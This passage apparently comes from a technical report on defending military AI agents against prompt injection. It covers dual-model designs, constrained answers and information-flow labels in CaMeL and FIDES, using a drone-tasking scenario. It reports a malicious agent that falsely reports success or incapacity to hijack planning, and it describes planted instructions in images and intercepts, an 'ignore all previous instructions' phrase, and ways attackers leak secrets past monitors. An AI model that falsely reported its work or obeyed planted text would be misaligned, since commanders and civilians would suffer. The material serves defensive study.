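The planning model can also write a new plan partway through, as long as it reads only data the enemy cannot write, such as the battery level of drone 2. If the battery is low, the model can switch to drone 3, and the enemy gains little from that.

This approach is much less useful for information about the enemy. An encrypted link can show that a picture came from the brigade's own drone, but the enemy can still park a wooden decoy launcher in front of the camera. If the planning model reads images, the enemy can also paint instructions to it on a roof. The picture is therefore untrusted input even when the camera and link are sound. Even a drone's report of its own position can be corrupted by false satellite-navigation signals. A strict version of this approach can replan when the brigade's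 own equipment breaks down, but it can hardly replan in response to a reported enemy launcher.

Kaer allows limited replanning for teams of agents. A trusted planner gives each agent a subtask. An agent that fails reports why by picking one of 12 fixed conditions, such as "information not found" or a contradiction between an earlier result and the evidence, and the planner reads only that condition. The planner can then repair the plan with seven operations, which include running a step again, giving it to another agent and inserting a new step. Finished steps stay as they are. Software checks the repaired plan against the policy, and the user must authorise any capability outside the original permission.

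An agent can still send false reports within these limits. Mallick and colleagues put one malicious agent in the team. When it falsely claimed that it lacked the means to do its job, the planner sometimes gave the job to the agent the attacker had chosen. This attack succeeded in 23% of trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 54% when the planner received a free-text explanation. Across all the attacks, 63 of 820 trials succeeded, compared with 199 with free text.

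The most successful attack on that model, at 34%, was to do no work and report success. Kaer replans only after a failure, so the false report did not trigger replanning. At the bridge, planted text could have the same effect if it led the reading agent to report that it had completed the search and found no launcher. A language model that checks each result stopped most of the attacks that relied on false success, but such a checker reads the attacker's output and can be manipulated too.

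The short list also keeps out facts that the planner needs. Kaer solved the same 8 of 14 test tasks with both GPT-5.6 models, and most of the other six depended on something the agents discovered along the way, such as where the missing data was. If an agent discovered that the launcher had moved to the ford, the planner would see only that the information was not found, and would have to guess where to look next.

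#### New plans with less authority afterwards

The agent can also read the untrusted text and lose some of its powers as a result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. The software hides untrusted results from the planning model until the model requests them. Once the model has seen them, the software treats everything the model writes as possibly influenced by an attacker, and the agent needs a person's approval for most consequential actions.

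The restricted agent may still send data to people already entitled to read it, an exception that matters for armed forces. This protects secrets, but the secrecy rules would not stop the agent from sending a false warning to a neighbouring brigade, which could cause troops to move.

The order of work therefore affects how often the agent has to ask for approval. If the agent sends the drone based on the patrol reports and then reads the residents' messages, the flight needs no approval, but if it reads the messages first, an officer has to approve the same flight. Before the planning model reads untrusted text, Prudentia makes it state why it needs to read the text and which calls it plans to make next.

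A person can also endorse the text, which means accepting it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs for the agent. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after asking once instead of ten times. With this and other changes, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions on AgentDojo than FIDES.

This works for a short email that the user can check in a minute, but a brigade would want a narrower endorsement. Prudentia's endorsement removes the restriction from everything that follows, so the agent can act with full authority on a planted instruction that the officer overlooks. An officer could instead endorse one location for one flight. A brigade could also lower the agent's authority in steps. After reading the residents' messages, the agent might still fly drone 2 inside the square but no longer nominate targets or send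 messages.

If an agent loses its authority when it reads untrusted content, an enemy can exploit that in war. To keep a drone on the ground, the enemy only has to give the agent a reason to read such content. If the radio link is also down, nobody can restore the agent's authority.

#### Return to a commander

A person can deal with news that the plan has no branch for. Xiang and colleagues argue that some questions need a person however good the model becomes, because the answer depends on what the user meant. The officer asked for a launcher near the bridge. If it is now 20 km away, only the officer can say whether it still matters.

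The enemy can influence both what a commander is asked to approve and how often. A commander who approves a flight to the ford relies on the same report the agent did. An enemy who plants thirty false sightings an hour can wear down whoever has to answer the requests, and Costa and colleagues cite such fatigue as a weakness of human confirmation.

Xiang and colleagues propose that a language model take over some of these decisions. The model would see the proposed change to the plan in a fixed format, but not the text that prompted it. They concede that this check rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim instead to make attacks harder to carry out. The model should catch an absurd change, such as a strike in reply to a request for pictures. It cannot tell a true sighting at the ford from a planted one, because both lead to the same proposed flight.

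Someone must decide in advance what happens if the link fails. Drones commonly have a preset routine for a lost link, such as circling and then flying home. An agent needs a similar rule for whether each action goes ahead if no one answers. An enemy can jam the radio to block actions that require an answer, or to get the others approved by default. A brigade could reasonably let a drone keep circling without an answer but let a target nomination lapse.

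### Branches and sequels in military planning

Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the 19th century, wrote that no plan of operations extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. On this view, an agent that cannot depart from its plan is useless in war.

Armed forces responded to the problem by planning for several outcomes. The US joint planning manual, Joint Publication 5-0, covers branches and sequels. A branch is an option within a plan for changing a force's mission or direction if an anticipated event occurs. A sequel is the next operation, which depends on how the current one ends. Staffs also identify decision points, the times and places where they expect the commander to have to choose, and list the information each choice will require. Targeting doctrine has long made a similar distinction between targets scheduled for a set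 time, targets kept on call until someone gives the word, and targets nobody foresaw, which go through a quicker process.

Military plans ordinarily include prepared branches, so the claim that fixed plans are unusable in war is too strong. The important difference is that a commander at a headquarters chooses the branch, and can doubt a report, ask for another look or reject all the prepared options. A plan-then-execute agent branches according to the result of a test on a value.

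Having a human choose between a plan's branches doesn't guarantee the right choice either. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade the German command that the main invasion would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks after the Normandy landings. False evidence was enough to make them choose the wrong response, without the Allies having to insert an order into any German plan.

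Moltke was also writing about whole campaigns, whereas the plan for one request at the bridge lasts a few minutes. When it ends, the officer can read the result and type a new request, and the agent writes a new plan from a trusted source. A series of short fixed plans is practical for a headquarters with a working link and an officer who has time to read.

Replanning through a new human request is least practical where armed forces most want agents, such as on a drone beyond radio range or in a network under attack, because nobody can type the request in time. There the agent has to rely on branches in its fixed plan, and staff must have judged each branch acceptable even if the evidence that triggers it is false. That probably rules out branches that end in a strike based on an untrusted report, but leaves many that move a drone or block a connection for a few minutes.

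US doctrine goes beyond branches and expects subordinates to depart from a plan that no longer serves the commander's intent. A lieutenant who finds the bridge destroyed may look for a ford without asking. The Army gives lieutenants this freedom because it has trained them to judge what they see and can hold them responsible for the result. To give an agent the same freedom, the brigade would have to let the reports determine what the agent does next.

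## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Even under a fixed plan, some model has to read the reports, including any that the enemy wrote. If that model can also call tools, it could carry out an order planted in a report. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed using one large language model (LLM) to read untrusted text and another to call tools.

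The privileged model takes the officer's request, plans and calls tools, but never reads untrusted input. That input goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. Willison advises designers to assume that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and stores each result under a name, and the privileged model receives only the names.

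### The drone request, step by step

| Step | What happens | What the privileged model sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller passes on the officer's request to find the launcher and put a drone over it | The request and the list of tools |
| 2 | The privileged model calls search_reports for the bridge, and the controller stores the four reports as REPORTS | The name REPORTS |
| 3 | The privileged model asks where the launcher is, according to REPORTS | Its own question |
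| 4 | The controller sends the question and the full text of the reports to the quarantined model, which writes an answer | Nothing |
| 5 | The controller stores the answer as LOCATION | The name LOCATION |
| 6 | The privileged model calls task_sensor with drone 2 and LOCATION | Its own call |
| 7 | The controller replaces the name with the stored value, the reference monitor checks the call, and the drone takes off | Notice that the call worked |
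| 8 | The privileged model writes a reply containing the name LOCATION, and the controller fills in the value on the officer's screen | Its own reply, without the value |

Only the quarantined model reads the residents' messages, at step 4. If one of them orders a strike, the most that model can do is return the order as its answer. The controller then stores the order as LOCATION, and task_sensor rejects it because it isn't a grid cell. A planted order to answer with a particular wrong cell would work better for the enemy, because that answer would pass the check.

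At step 7, the monitor has to check the call after the controller has filled in the value. Until then, the call contains only the word LOCATION, so the monitor can't apply a rule about the 10 km square.

The privileged model can choose its steps one at a time, but the names give it almost no information to base a choice on. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, the planner gets the same name back whether or not the search found anything. If the four reports mention no launcher, the privileged model will still order a flight. With names alone, this design can therefore finish only the tasks that a fixed plan could finish.

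Willison called his solution "pretty bad", mainly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. Some versions let such text through by design. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing teams of agents, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each document and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model is instructed not to reproduce anything that looks like a command, but it may ignore that instruction if a planted message has taken it over. Willison's proposal forbids the privileged model from reading such summaries, so anyone buying a "dual-model" system needs to ask what its privileged model reads.

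A correct version still leaves the enemy two openings, and the first is the answer itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to study what agents can leak. In its model of this design, planted text can only corrupt an answer, but the attacker decides how that answer depends on everything the quarantined model received, including secrets. Suppose one of the patrol reports gives the position of a hidden observation post inside the permitted square. A planted message could tell the quarantined model to give that position as the launcher's location. Drone 2 would then circle over the post, and an enemy watching the sky would learn where the post is, even though no rule was broken.

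An attack can also work through the officer, because whatever the quarantined model writes can appear on the officer's screen at step 8. Willison warns that language models are good at producing persuasive text. The model could return a "location" followed by two sentences urging the officer to nominate a target, which the officer has the power to do. Requiring locations to be grid cells prevents this, but summaries could still contain such text.

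### One reader for each report

In the trace above, one quarantined model reads all four reports together, so a resident's message can affect what the model writes about a patrol's. The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate quarantined model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model decides whether each file is an invoice (the "map" step), and the assistant then sends the matching files (the "reduce" step). A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve that by writing a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect the answer about any other file.

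Suppose an agent has to say which of 40 reports mention a launcher, and the enemy wrote 10 of the reports. If one model reads all 40, a single planted message could change every answer. If a separate model reads each report, the enemy controls 10 answers. If the software then passes on only the number of reports that mention a launcher, the enemy can shift that number by at most 10.

The reduce step also has to be safe. It can be an ordinary program that uses an operation that a few bad inputs can't distort much. It can also be a model with tools, as long as the answers it receives are in a form, such as a number, that can't hold an instruction.

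*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent that combines both ideas. A quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Software then takes the median of each score, so one planted review has little effect on the result.

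A median only works while the enemy writes fewer than half of the inputs, and at the bridge the enemy may have written two of the four reports. If the patrols place the launcher in columns 450 and 451 of the grid and both planted messages place it in column 400, the median is column 425, which puts the drone about 2.5 km from the launcher.

Map-reduce also loses the connections between reports. One patrol may have seen a vehicle drive into a wood, and another may have heard a heavy engine there an hour later. A human analyst would connect the two reports, but no model in this design reads both.

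### Answers in a declared form

The privileged model can react to the reports only if it receives some information about their content. Willison allowed one exception to his rule, letting the quarantined model choose from a fixed set of categories provided that ordinary software checks the reply before passing it on. Later designs build on this exception by using a schema, which declares the form an answer must take. Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, a choice from a list written in advance, and short combinations of these. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also allows dates.

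Software can enforce the format of a model's answer after the model has replied. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents under strict permissions, a small program asks a fresh quarantined model one question about a web page and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". It returns "unclear" for any other reply, a failure or a timeout.

Constrained decoding enforces the form while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software works out from the text so far which tokens could come next in a valid answer. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, so their probability is zero, and the model picks from the valid ones. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a data record that starts with an opening brace. Only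 a quotation mark, to start a field name, or a closing brace can follow.

The same method works for a grid reference. The software permits only digits until the model has written ten, and then the model has to stop. If only two digits remain, the software also blocks any token that contains three digits.

If the software is exact, every finished answer has the right form, whatever the planted text contains. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the model may still fail to finish or give a wrong answer. A strict form can also cause errors. If the schema has no way to report an empty search, a model that finds no launcher in four reports must still produce ten digits.

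### How much the enemy can choose

A form limits how many different answers the enemy can cause. The limit is usually measured in bits, and a field with N possible values carries log₂ N bits.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of six vehicle types | 6 | 2.6 |
| Six-digit grid reference in a 100 km square (a cell 100 m wide) | 1 million | 19.9 |
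| Ten-digit grid reference in the same square (a cell 1 m wide) | 10 billion | 33.2 |
| Free text of 30 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000³⁰ | 498 |

The number of possible values multiplies across a form's fields, so their bits add. A form with a yes-or-no answer, one of six vehicle types and a ten-digit reference has 2 × 6 × 10 billion = 120 billion possible versions, or about 36.8 bits. The ten-digit reference can carry as much information as two tokens of free text. Free text has no useful limit, because each further token adds up to 16.6 bits and the enemy can write whole sentences.

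These figures are upper limits that hold only if no information gets through another way. *L3M* limits a web page to 1.6 bits per question, provided the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing more. If a failed call looked different from "unclear", the page could use the failure as a fourth answer. Repeated questions also add up, since a hundred yes-or-no answers can carry 100 bits. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists so an attacker can't use one to spell out a message.

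They put no such cap on the size of a number, arguing that a number can't hold an instruction. That is true of a score from 0 to 10, but a 300-digit number carries almost 1,000 bits, enough to encode about 125 letters. A privileged model probably wouldn't decode the text, but stating a range removes the doubt with no downside.

Nobody has established how many bits a value needs before it can work as an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could safely receive the names of outside functions if each had at most 30 characters. In a 2025 post about their design patterns, Willison doubted this and invented a name of that length that reads like advice to run a command that deletes files. A brigade's form might have a similar weakness in a field for village names. The software could instead make the model choose from the names on the map.

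A field that carries few bits can still cause serious harm. Suppose a form asks whether a building contains civilians, and "no" allows the building onto the strike list. An enemy who controls that one bit can get civilians killed, and may want to if the deaths would discredit the brigade. A false ten-digit grid reference carries 33 bits but may only waste a flight. The extra precision of a ten-digit reference makes no difference to a drone camera that sees the whole area, but it determines which house a guided shell hits. Staff therefore need to judge each field by the worst action that any of its values can trigger.

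FIDES lets a policy account for how much information an answer can carry. Costa and colleagues rank answer types by this capacity, from yes or no, through lists of options, to free text, and attach the type to the value's label.

### How often planted text changes the choice

The bit count shows what an enemy could achieve with full control of the quarantined model, but not how often planted text changes the model's choice. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested this on Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text. Jev receives a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns its choice along with a probability for each option.

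Wu and Lim combined 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, to get 510 cases. In each case, Jev read a tool result that contained the attacker's text and chose the next action. It usually had three options: finish the user's task, call the same tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted. The main study used 54,060 calls.

The benchmark's original attacks led Jev to choose the attacker's tool in 9 of 510 cases (1.8%) and raised the probability of that choice by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Adding an order to ignore all previous instructions strengthens attacks on some models that write text, but here it reduced the number of successful attacks to zero.

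Wu and Lim then simulated an attacker who could see Jev's probabilities and reword the text up to 24 times. With the best wording found for each case, the average probability of the attacker's choice rose from 4.3% to 8.4%. The attack succeeded in 18 cases (3.5%), where success meant working in at least three of five new calls.

The successful attacks were concentrated in two situations. In 13 cases, the attacker's option was already ahead of the safe one or within 10 percentage points of it before any rewording, and all 13 attacks succeeded. When the safe option had a bigger lead, attacks succeeded in 4 of 29 cases where the attacker's text made up most of the tool result, and in 1 of 468 where it was part of something longer.

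Wu and Lim conclude that restricting a model to declared options does not by itself establish resistance to prompt injection, and the results support this. The results are weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because the study covered one version of one commercial model, and 14 of the 18 successes involved a single attacker goal, an emergency dispatch. The attacker had only 72 wordings to choose from, far fewer than the attackers who broke the twelve published defences. A determined attacker could probably succeed more than 3.5% of the time.

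Both dangerous situations are common in war. Reports often conflict, which leaves no option clearly better than the others, and an enemy may have written every word of an intercepted message or captured document. Wu and Lim's low overall rate comes mostly from cases where the attacker's text was a small part of the material and the right choice was clear.

### What a form costs in tests

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each with and without restricted answers, and measured how many tasks each version completed and how often a planted instruction succeeded.

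| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, restricted answers | Successful attacks, ordinary agent | Successful attacks, restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are weak evidence of protection because each agent faced only one fixed attack text. The reason to expect protection is that the privileged model never read the attacker's words. The task completion figures are more informative. Restricted answers did not reduce task completion when the agent needed only review scores or a list of free time slots, but the bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs with them.

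The bug-fixing agent lost this much even with an elaborate form. The quarantined model read the bug report and filled in the form by picking one of 52 bug types, estimating the size of the fix, and listing the suspicious parts of the program by file and line number. A planning model that never saw the report used the form to write three repair plans in plain language. Another model, which had seen the report, compared the plans and returned only the number of the best one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of ordinary-language explanation in bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to design the form.

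Intelligence reports resemble bug reports more than calendars, so a brigade should expect a loss closer to the bottom row. The numbered-plan technique could still be useful. The privileged model could write three courses of action before any model reads the reports, and the quarantined model could then choose one, which gives the enemy 1.6 bits of influence over the plan.

*Twin Agent* (2026) identifies another reason for these losses. The quarantined model has to compress everything it has read, although the privileged model may need only a small part of it for its next decision. The privileged model can ask follow-up questions, but because it hasn't read the report, it can ask only about things it anticipates.

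### Imagery, intercepts and captured documents

A schema removes different information from each kind of source, and some of what it removes would have exposed a deception.

Drone pictures can carry instructions too. A model that accepts images cuts the picture into small squares, converts each square into a list of numbers, and processes these lists in the same sequence as the words of the question. Words painted on a roof therefore enter the model as part of the image, and a filter that checks only typed text misses them. Willison wrote about image-based attacks on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, in October 2023.

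Words in a picture can also mislead a model without giving it an instruction. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, classified the apple as an iPod. A schema would not have prevented this, because "iPod" was one of the permitted answers. The military equivalent would be a red cross or a friendly unit's marking on a launcher, or the word "launcher" on a bus.

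For a picture of a vehicle, the form might ask for the type, location and time. A human analyst might write that the vehicle is probably a launcher, but that netting covers half of it, no tracks lead to it, and it hasn't moved in three days. The netting is a reason for doubt, and the missing tracks suggest a decoy. The form would record only "launcher", the location and the time. It would also omit the most revealing fact, that someone had painted a message to an AI on the roof.

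Intercepted radio traffic usually passes through several models before anyone uses it. One transcribes the speech, another may translate it, and a third fills in the form. Willison warns that a planted instruction can survive such a chain, so the transcript and the translation are as untrusted as the original signal. A form with fields for the unit, place and planned time would record "we might move tomorrow if the fuel comes" as a move tomorrow. It would also omit how the message was sent. In the Second World War, British listeners learned to recognise individual German Morse operators by their rhythm. A familiar unit name sent in an unfamiliar rhythm could be a sign of deception, but the form would record only the name.

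Captured documents pose a different problem because an enemy order consists of instructions, and a filter that removed them all would also remove the intelligence. The quarantined model has to report "move to the ford at dawn" without treating it as a task. If it fails, it still can't act on the order, because it has no tools.

The form for a document might record its date, its unit and the places it mentions. It would omit crossings-out, notes in the margin and whether anyone had signed it, and probably also how the brigade got the document. In 1943, British intelligence left false invasion plans on a body off the coast of Spain for the Germans to find, and the German command believed them. The best reason for suspicion was how conveniently the papers had turned up, which the Germans could not have learned from the text.

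Adding fields recovers some of this. Nearly every list should include "unclear" as an option, and a form can ask whether a vehicle has left tracks. A confidence field helps against ordinary mistakes but not against an enemy who has taken over the model, since planted text can make it report high confidence as easily as a false location. For the rest, the controller can store the quarantined model's free-text remarks under a name and show them only to a human analyst. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent handles meeting descriptions this way, copying them into the calendar without letting the privileged model read them. The analyst then sees the model's doubts and the context, but also anything the enemy has written to persuade a human reader.

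## Information-flow labels and capabilities

When the privileged model orders the flight to the bridge, the reference monitor receives a drone number and a grid cell. It can check that the cell lies inside the permitted square, but not whether a patrol or the enemy supplied it. Information-flow control tracks the source by labeling every value as it enters the system with where it came from and who may read it. Software then computes a label for everything the agent makes from that value. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics for ordinary programs in 1976, and two designs for language-model agents, CaMeL and FIDES, build on it.

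### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest version, each label has two settings. A resident's public post is untrusted and public, while a patrol's report sent over the authenticated link is trusted and secret.

The settings have an order, which determines where data may go. Trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, and public data may go anywhere that accepts secret data, but neither works in reverse. With ⊑ for "may flow to", trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. This is the join, written ⊔:

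- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ secret = secret

A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join and a meet, though these systems use only the join. Integrity and confidentiality together give a lattice of four labels. Trusted, public data can go anywhere, and untrusted, secret data can go almost nowhere. The resident's post (untrusted and public) and the patrol's report (trusted and secret) lie between these extremes, and neither can be used everywhere the other can. Their join is untrusted and secret, so the agent should not act on a summary of the two and cannot release it.

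Costa and colleagues also describe labels made of sets of people. A confidentiality label can list the permitted readers, and the join of two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If the brigade and the division may read one report, and the brigade and the air force may read another, only the brigade may read a summary of the two. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written to a value, and the join merges the lists. As a task goes on, the list of permitted readers therefore shrinks and the list of possible writers grows.

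Armed forces know confidentiality labels as classification markings. The matching rules for integrity come from Kenneth Biba, who published them in 1977 at the research organisation MITRE. Narisetty and colleagues apply his two rules to agents:

- Anyone who reads data below their own integrity level drops to the level of that data.
- Nobody may write to anything above their current level.

An agent that reads a resident's message is therefore labeled untrusted and can no longer make calls that require trust. Without the rule on reading, the agent would still be trusted after reading planted text, and the untrusted label would have no effect without the rule on writing.

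### The drone request, label by label

Suppose the brigade writes a policy with a rule for each consequential tool. For task_sensor, trusted text must have led to the call and to the choice of drone, but the location may be untrusted if it lies inside the 10 km square. For nominate_target, everything must be trusted. For send_message, the recipient must be trusted and must be permitted to read everything in the message.

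The officer makes the usual request, and the software labels each value as it appears.

| Value | Where it comes from | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The officer's terminal | Trusted | Brigade |
| PATROLS | Two reports over the authenticated link | Trusted | Brigade |
| RESIDENTS | Two messages from the public | Untrusted | Anyone |
| CELL_ALL | A quarantined model's reading of all four | Untrusted | Brigade |
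| CELL_PATROLS | A quarantined model's reading of PATROLS only | Trusted | Brigade |

CELL_ALL inherits its integrity label from the residents' messages and its permitted readers from the patrol reports. The monitor then applies the policy to each action the planner attempts.

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| task_sensor with drone 2 and CELL_ALL | Allowed inside the square | The policy accepts an untrusted location for a flight |
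| nominate_target with CELL_ALL | Refused | The residents' messages could have influenced the location |
| nominate_target with CELL_PATROLS | Allowed by the labels | Nothing untrusted influenced the call |
| send_message to the town's mayor with CELL_ALL | Refused | The mayor may not read the patrol reports |

The third row shows why a brigade still needs an allow-list. The officer asked for a drone, so a nomination is wrong even when every label is in order, because labels record who could have influenced a call but not whether anyone wanted it.

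The trace assumes that only quarantined models read the reports. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything, so after it reads one resident's message, everything it writes counts as untrusted, as in Prudentia. The monitor would then refuse even a flight to the patrols' location. One reason for this strictness is that, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, a monitor that receives only tool calls cannot observe how a model turned untrusted text into an argument. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, in which software estimates which inputs affected an answer and has the model answer again using only those inputs. If the patrol reports were enough, the new answer would be trusted.

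### CaMeL: a program whose values carry their sources

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the design partly developed at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, describe how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of the language Python. For the bridge, the program could be three lines long:

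```
reports = search_reports("bridge")
cell = ask_quarantined_model("Where is the launcher?", reports, GridCell)
task_sensor(2, cell)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs these lines in order, calling the tools, passing text to the quarantined model and storing the results. With each value it stores what CaMeL calls a capability, which lists the value's sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

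Since the 1960s, "capability" in operating systems has meant an unforgeable token that names an object and gives its holder the right to use it. A CaMeL capability describes a value but grants no rights, and the policy determines what the agent may do with that value.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the general approach code-then-execute and regard it as the extreme form of the two-model design. As with a fixed plan, planted text can still change the content of a call already in the program. Nikolaou and colleagues describe capabilities as the answer to this problem, but capabilities solve it only where the policy refuses untrusted values. In the third line of the program, the interpreter records that residents are among the sources of the cell, but if the brigade accepts untrusted locations for flights, the enemy can still choose the cell.

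CaMeLoT uses a finer order of trust than the two settings above. Values written into the program rank highest, followed by the user's request, the output of outside tools, and last the output of the quarantined model. A derived value takes the lowest rank among its inputs. Under this order, CELL_PATROLS would rank below a resident's raw message, and nominate_target would reject it. The low rank makes some sense, since a model can misread even a genuine report, but it would stop the brigade from nominating any location that a model had extracted.

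The tracking must also be free of errors, and CaMeL's is not. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that when an untrusted value is inserted into text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. A program that inserted an untrusted location into the sentence "Launcher seen at ..." would therefore produce a trusted sentence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python, whose programs can change the type of a value, jump elsewhere after an error and inspect their own workings. It recommends a purpose-built language, as ACE's designers did for their plans.

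### FIDES: hiding only what would lower trust

The basic two-model design hides every tool result from the planner. Microsoft's FIDES compares the label of each part of a result with the label of the planner's conversation so far. If showing a part would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It shows the other parts directly.

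At the bridge, the planner would read both patrol reports in full but see only names in place of the residents' messages. The comparison can go field by field, so the planner could still see the arrival time that the brigade's own server stamped on each message. If a patrol reports that the launcher has crossed into the next brigade's area, the planner can read this and decide to warn that brigade, which a planner that sees only names could not do.

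When the planner needs something from a hidden message, it can open the variable holding it, which marks the whole conversation as untrusted, or it can have a quarantined model answer in a restricted form. The answer is returned in a new variable whose label records its integrity and type, so a policy can let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them, so their results provide little evidence about how safe or useful such answers are.

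Trusted data can also lead a planner to a bad decision. In one banking test, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but not the descriptions. It assumed that one large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, because no untrusted data had influenced the decision. A brigade's agent could nominate a target on equally poor grounds from genuine patrol reports.

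Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports for a piece of software. One report contains a planted instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but FIDES labels its contents private and refuses to post them. FIDES also refuses to let the agent write any file, because the conversation contains untrusted text. A setting turns these refusals into requests for human approval. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model.

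The release covers the main mechanism but leaves out much that a headquarters would need. Microsoft acknowledges that one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless somebody removes it, and that approval requests do not show the user the full reasoning behind the labels. An officer would have to decide on a nomination without seeing which of forty reports had made it untrusted.

### What the labels guarantee

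FIDES enforces its policy regardless of what the planner writes, running a tool call only if its labels satisfy the rule for that tool. Costa and colleagues set out two basic rules. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone determined the call and its arguments. The second allows a tool to send out information only if every recipient may read it. The second rule does not by itself stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent still cannot send a secret to anyone not permitted to read it.

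How much this protects depends on how much influence the labels capture. For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose we take a run and repeat exactly the same steps, starting from stored data with the same public values but possibly different secrets. Explicit secrecy requires the public data to be the same at the end of both runs.

The weakness of explicit secrecy is that it holds the agent's steps fixed. Suppose again that the agent sends a public message about a road closure only when a secret report mentions a launcher. Replacing the report with one that mentions no launcher and repeating the same steps produces the same message, so the plan satisfies explicit secrecy. But the agent would never have sent the message if it had read the other report, so anyone who receives it can learn that the secret report mentioned a launcher. Researchers call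 this an implicit flow. Each such decision reveals at most one bit, but the bits add up over a long task.

Untrusted data can influence a call without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose an officer specifies the drone and the crossing, but a resident's message determines whether the flight takes place. Every argument of the call is trusted, yet an enemy who controls the message decides whether the drone flies. The monitor can detect this only if the call also carries the label of the data that prompted it.

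Noninterference is the stronger property that covers these cases. For confidentiality, it requires that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can see, including which steps the agent takes. For integrity, it requires that changing the untrusted inputs changes nothing labelled trusted. Costa and colleagues judged it too strict for confidentiality, because once any tool had read a secret, the agent could no longer use a tool with publicly visible effects. This would be unworkable for a brigade, because the enemy can see a drone over the bridge, so reading one secret report would ground every drone. Acting on intelligence nearly always reveals something, and a commander has to decide how much to reveal.

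CaMeL partly tracks influence through branches. When a program tests a secret value, the interpreter treats every tool call inside that branch as dependent on the secret. Garby and colleagues show that this misses the effect of a branch the program skips. Suppose a variable starts as "no" and changes to "yes" if a secret report mentions a launcher. If the report mentions none, the variable stays "no" and keeps its public label, although anyone who reads it can now infer what the report said. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL does not track the software that restarts failed programs, so information can leak through repeated attempts. CaMeL's own developers had demonstrated side channels, which are leaks through something other than the data, such as errors or timing. FIDES's proof also leaves out timing and the size of network traffic.

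### Noninterference when the model is random

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. It labels each value, the model's conversation and the current position in the program. If a program tests a secret, it may not then write to a conversation labelled public, because the presence or absence of the new text would reveal the secret.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the guarantee has to be about probabilities. It applies to two runs that differ only in the residents' messages, as seen by an observer who sees only trusted outputs, here the choice of drone.

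| | Drone 2 | Drone 3 | Run does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Planted text, permitted change | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| Planted text, forbidden change | 30% | 66% | 4% |

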